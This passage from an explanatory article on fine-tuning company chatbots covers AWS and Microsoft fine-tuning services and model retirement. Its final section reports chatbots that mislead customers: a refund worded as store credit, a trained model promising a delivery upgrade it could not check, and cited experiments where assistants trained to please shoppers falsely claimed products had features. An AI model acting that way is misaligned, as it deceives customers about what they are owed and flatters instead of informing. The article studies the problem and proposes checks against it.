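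Amazon mostly offers open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several versions of Qwen. Customers don't have to manage the computers used for training. Bedrock, another Amazon service, offers reinforcement learning on fewer models. Its customers can score responses with their own code or a judge model, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

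Microsoft's position is less certain. The table uses its May 2026 list, updated for GPT-5, which Microsoft (2026) opened to approved customers that month. But Microsoft had scheduled GPT-4.1 for retirement on October 14, 2026, so GPT-4o may be the only model left for DPO. Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o for its current customers, as davevoutila wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026). A new customer should check what is available before collecting any data. Microsoft also charges by the hour to host a fine-tuned model, even when nobody uses it.

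A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it, as the ABC did, can keep using it indefinitely. Otherwise, the company should expect to lose its fine-tuned model within a few years. The style guide, prompts and test set will still be useful for the next model, but the pairs will be less useful because their rejected responses show the faults of an older chatbot.

### When the company and the customer want different things

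A company's voice is usually harmless to customers, but it becomes a problem when pleasant wording hides something they would want to know. Suppose a shopper is entitled to a \$60 refund, but the retailer would rather give store credit. Its chatbot could write "Great news! We'd love to give you \$60 to spend on anything in our store!" The message is clear but doesn't mention the refund. Annotators ranking by tone would still put it above "You can have a \$60 refund or store credit", and accuracy checkers would find no false statement.

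In a milder example from the Good Vibes demonstration, a customer asked whether they could upgrade to faster delivery while their package was still being processed. The original model replied that it depended on the store's policies. The trained version said there was "a good chance" and offered to check the order, although it had no policy to consult and no access to orders. One response can't show that training caused the change, but the judge scored enthusiasm and wasn't designed to penalize a promise that the store might not keep.

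Training can unintentionally make this worse. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, assistants trained to satisfy shoppers became much more likely to claim that a product had the feature the shopper wanted. A retailer that measured success by fewer refunds could get a similar result, because the chatbot would score well whenever customers gave up or didn't realize what they could ask for.

Fine-tuning services may not catch a chatbot that misleads customers about what a company owes them. OpenAI tests fine-tuned models in 13 safety categories, such as harassment, self-harm and illegal acts, and blocks models that fail too often, but none of the categories specifically covers this problem. OpenAI tells customers to run their own tests as well.

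The list of facts for each prompt is the best place to deal with this. If it includes "the shopper can have their money back", a response that mentions only store credit fails before anyone ranks its tone. Someone who isn't responsible for keeping refunds down should write the lists for refunds, cancellations, complaints and safety recalls. The retailer can also show responses to people outside the company and ask what they think the shopper is entitled to. If many of them answer "store credit", the response is misleading, even if they liked it.
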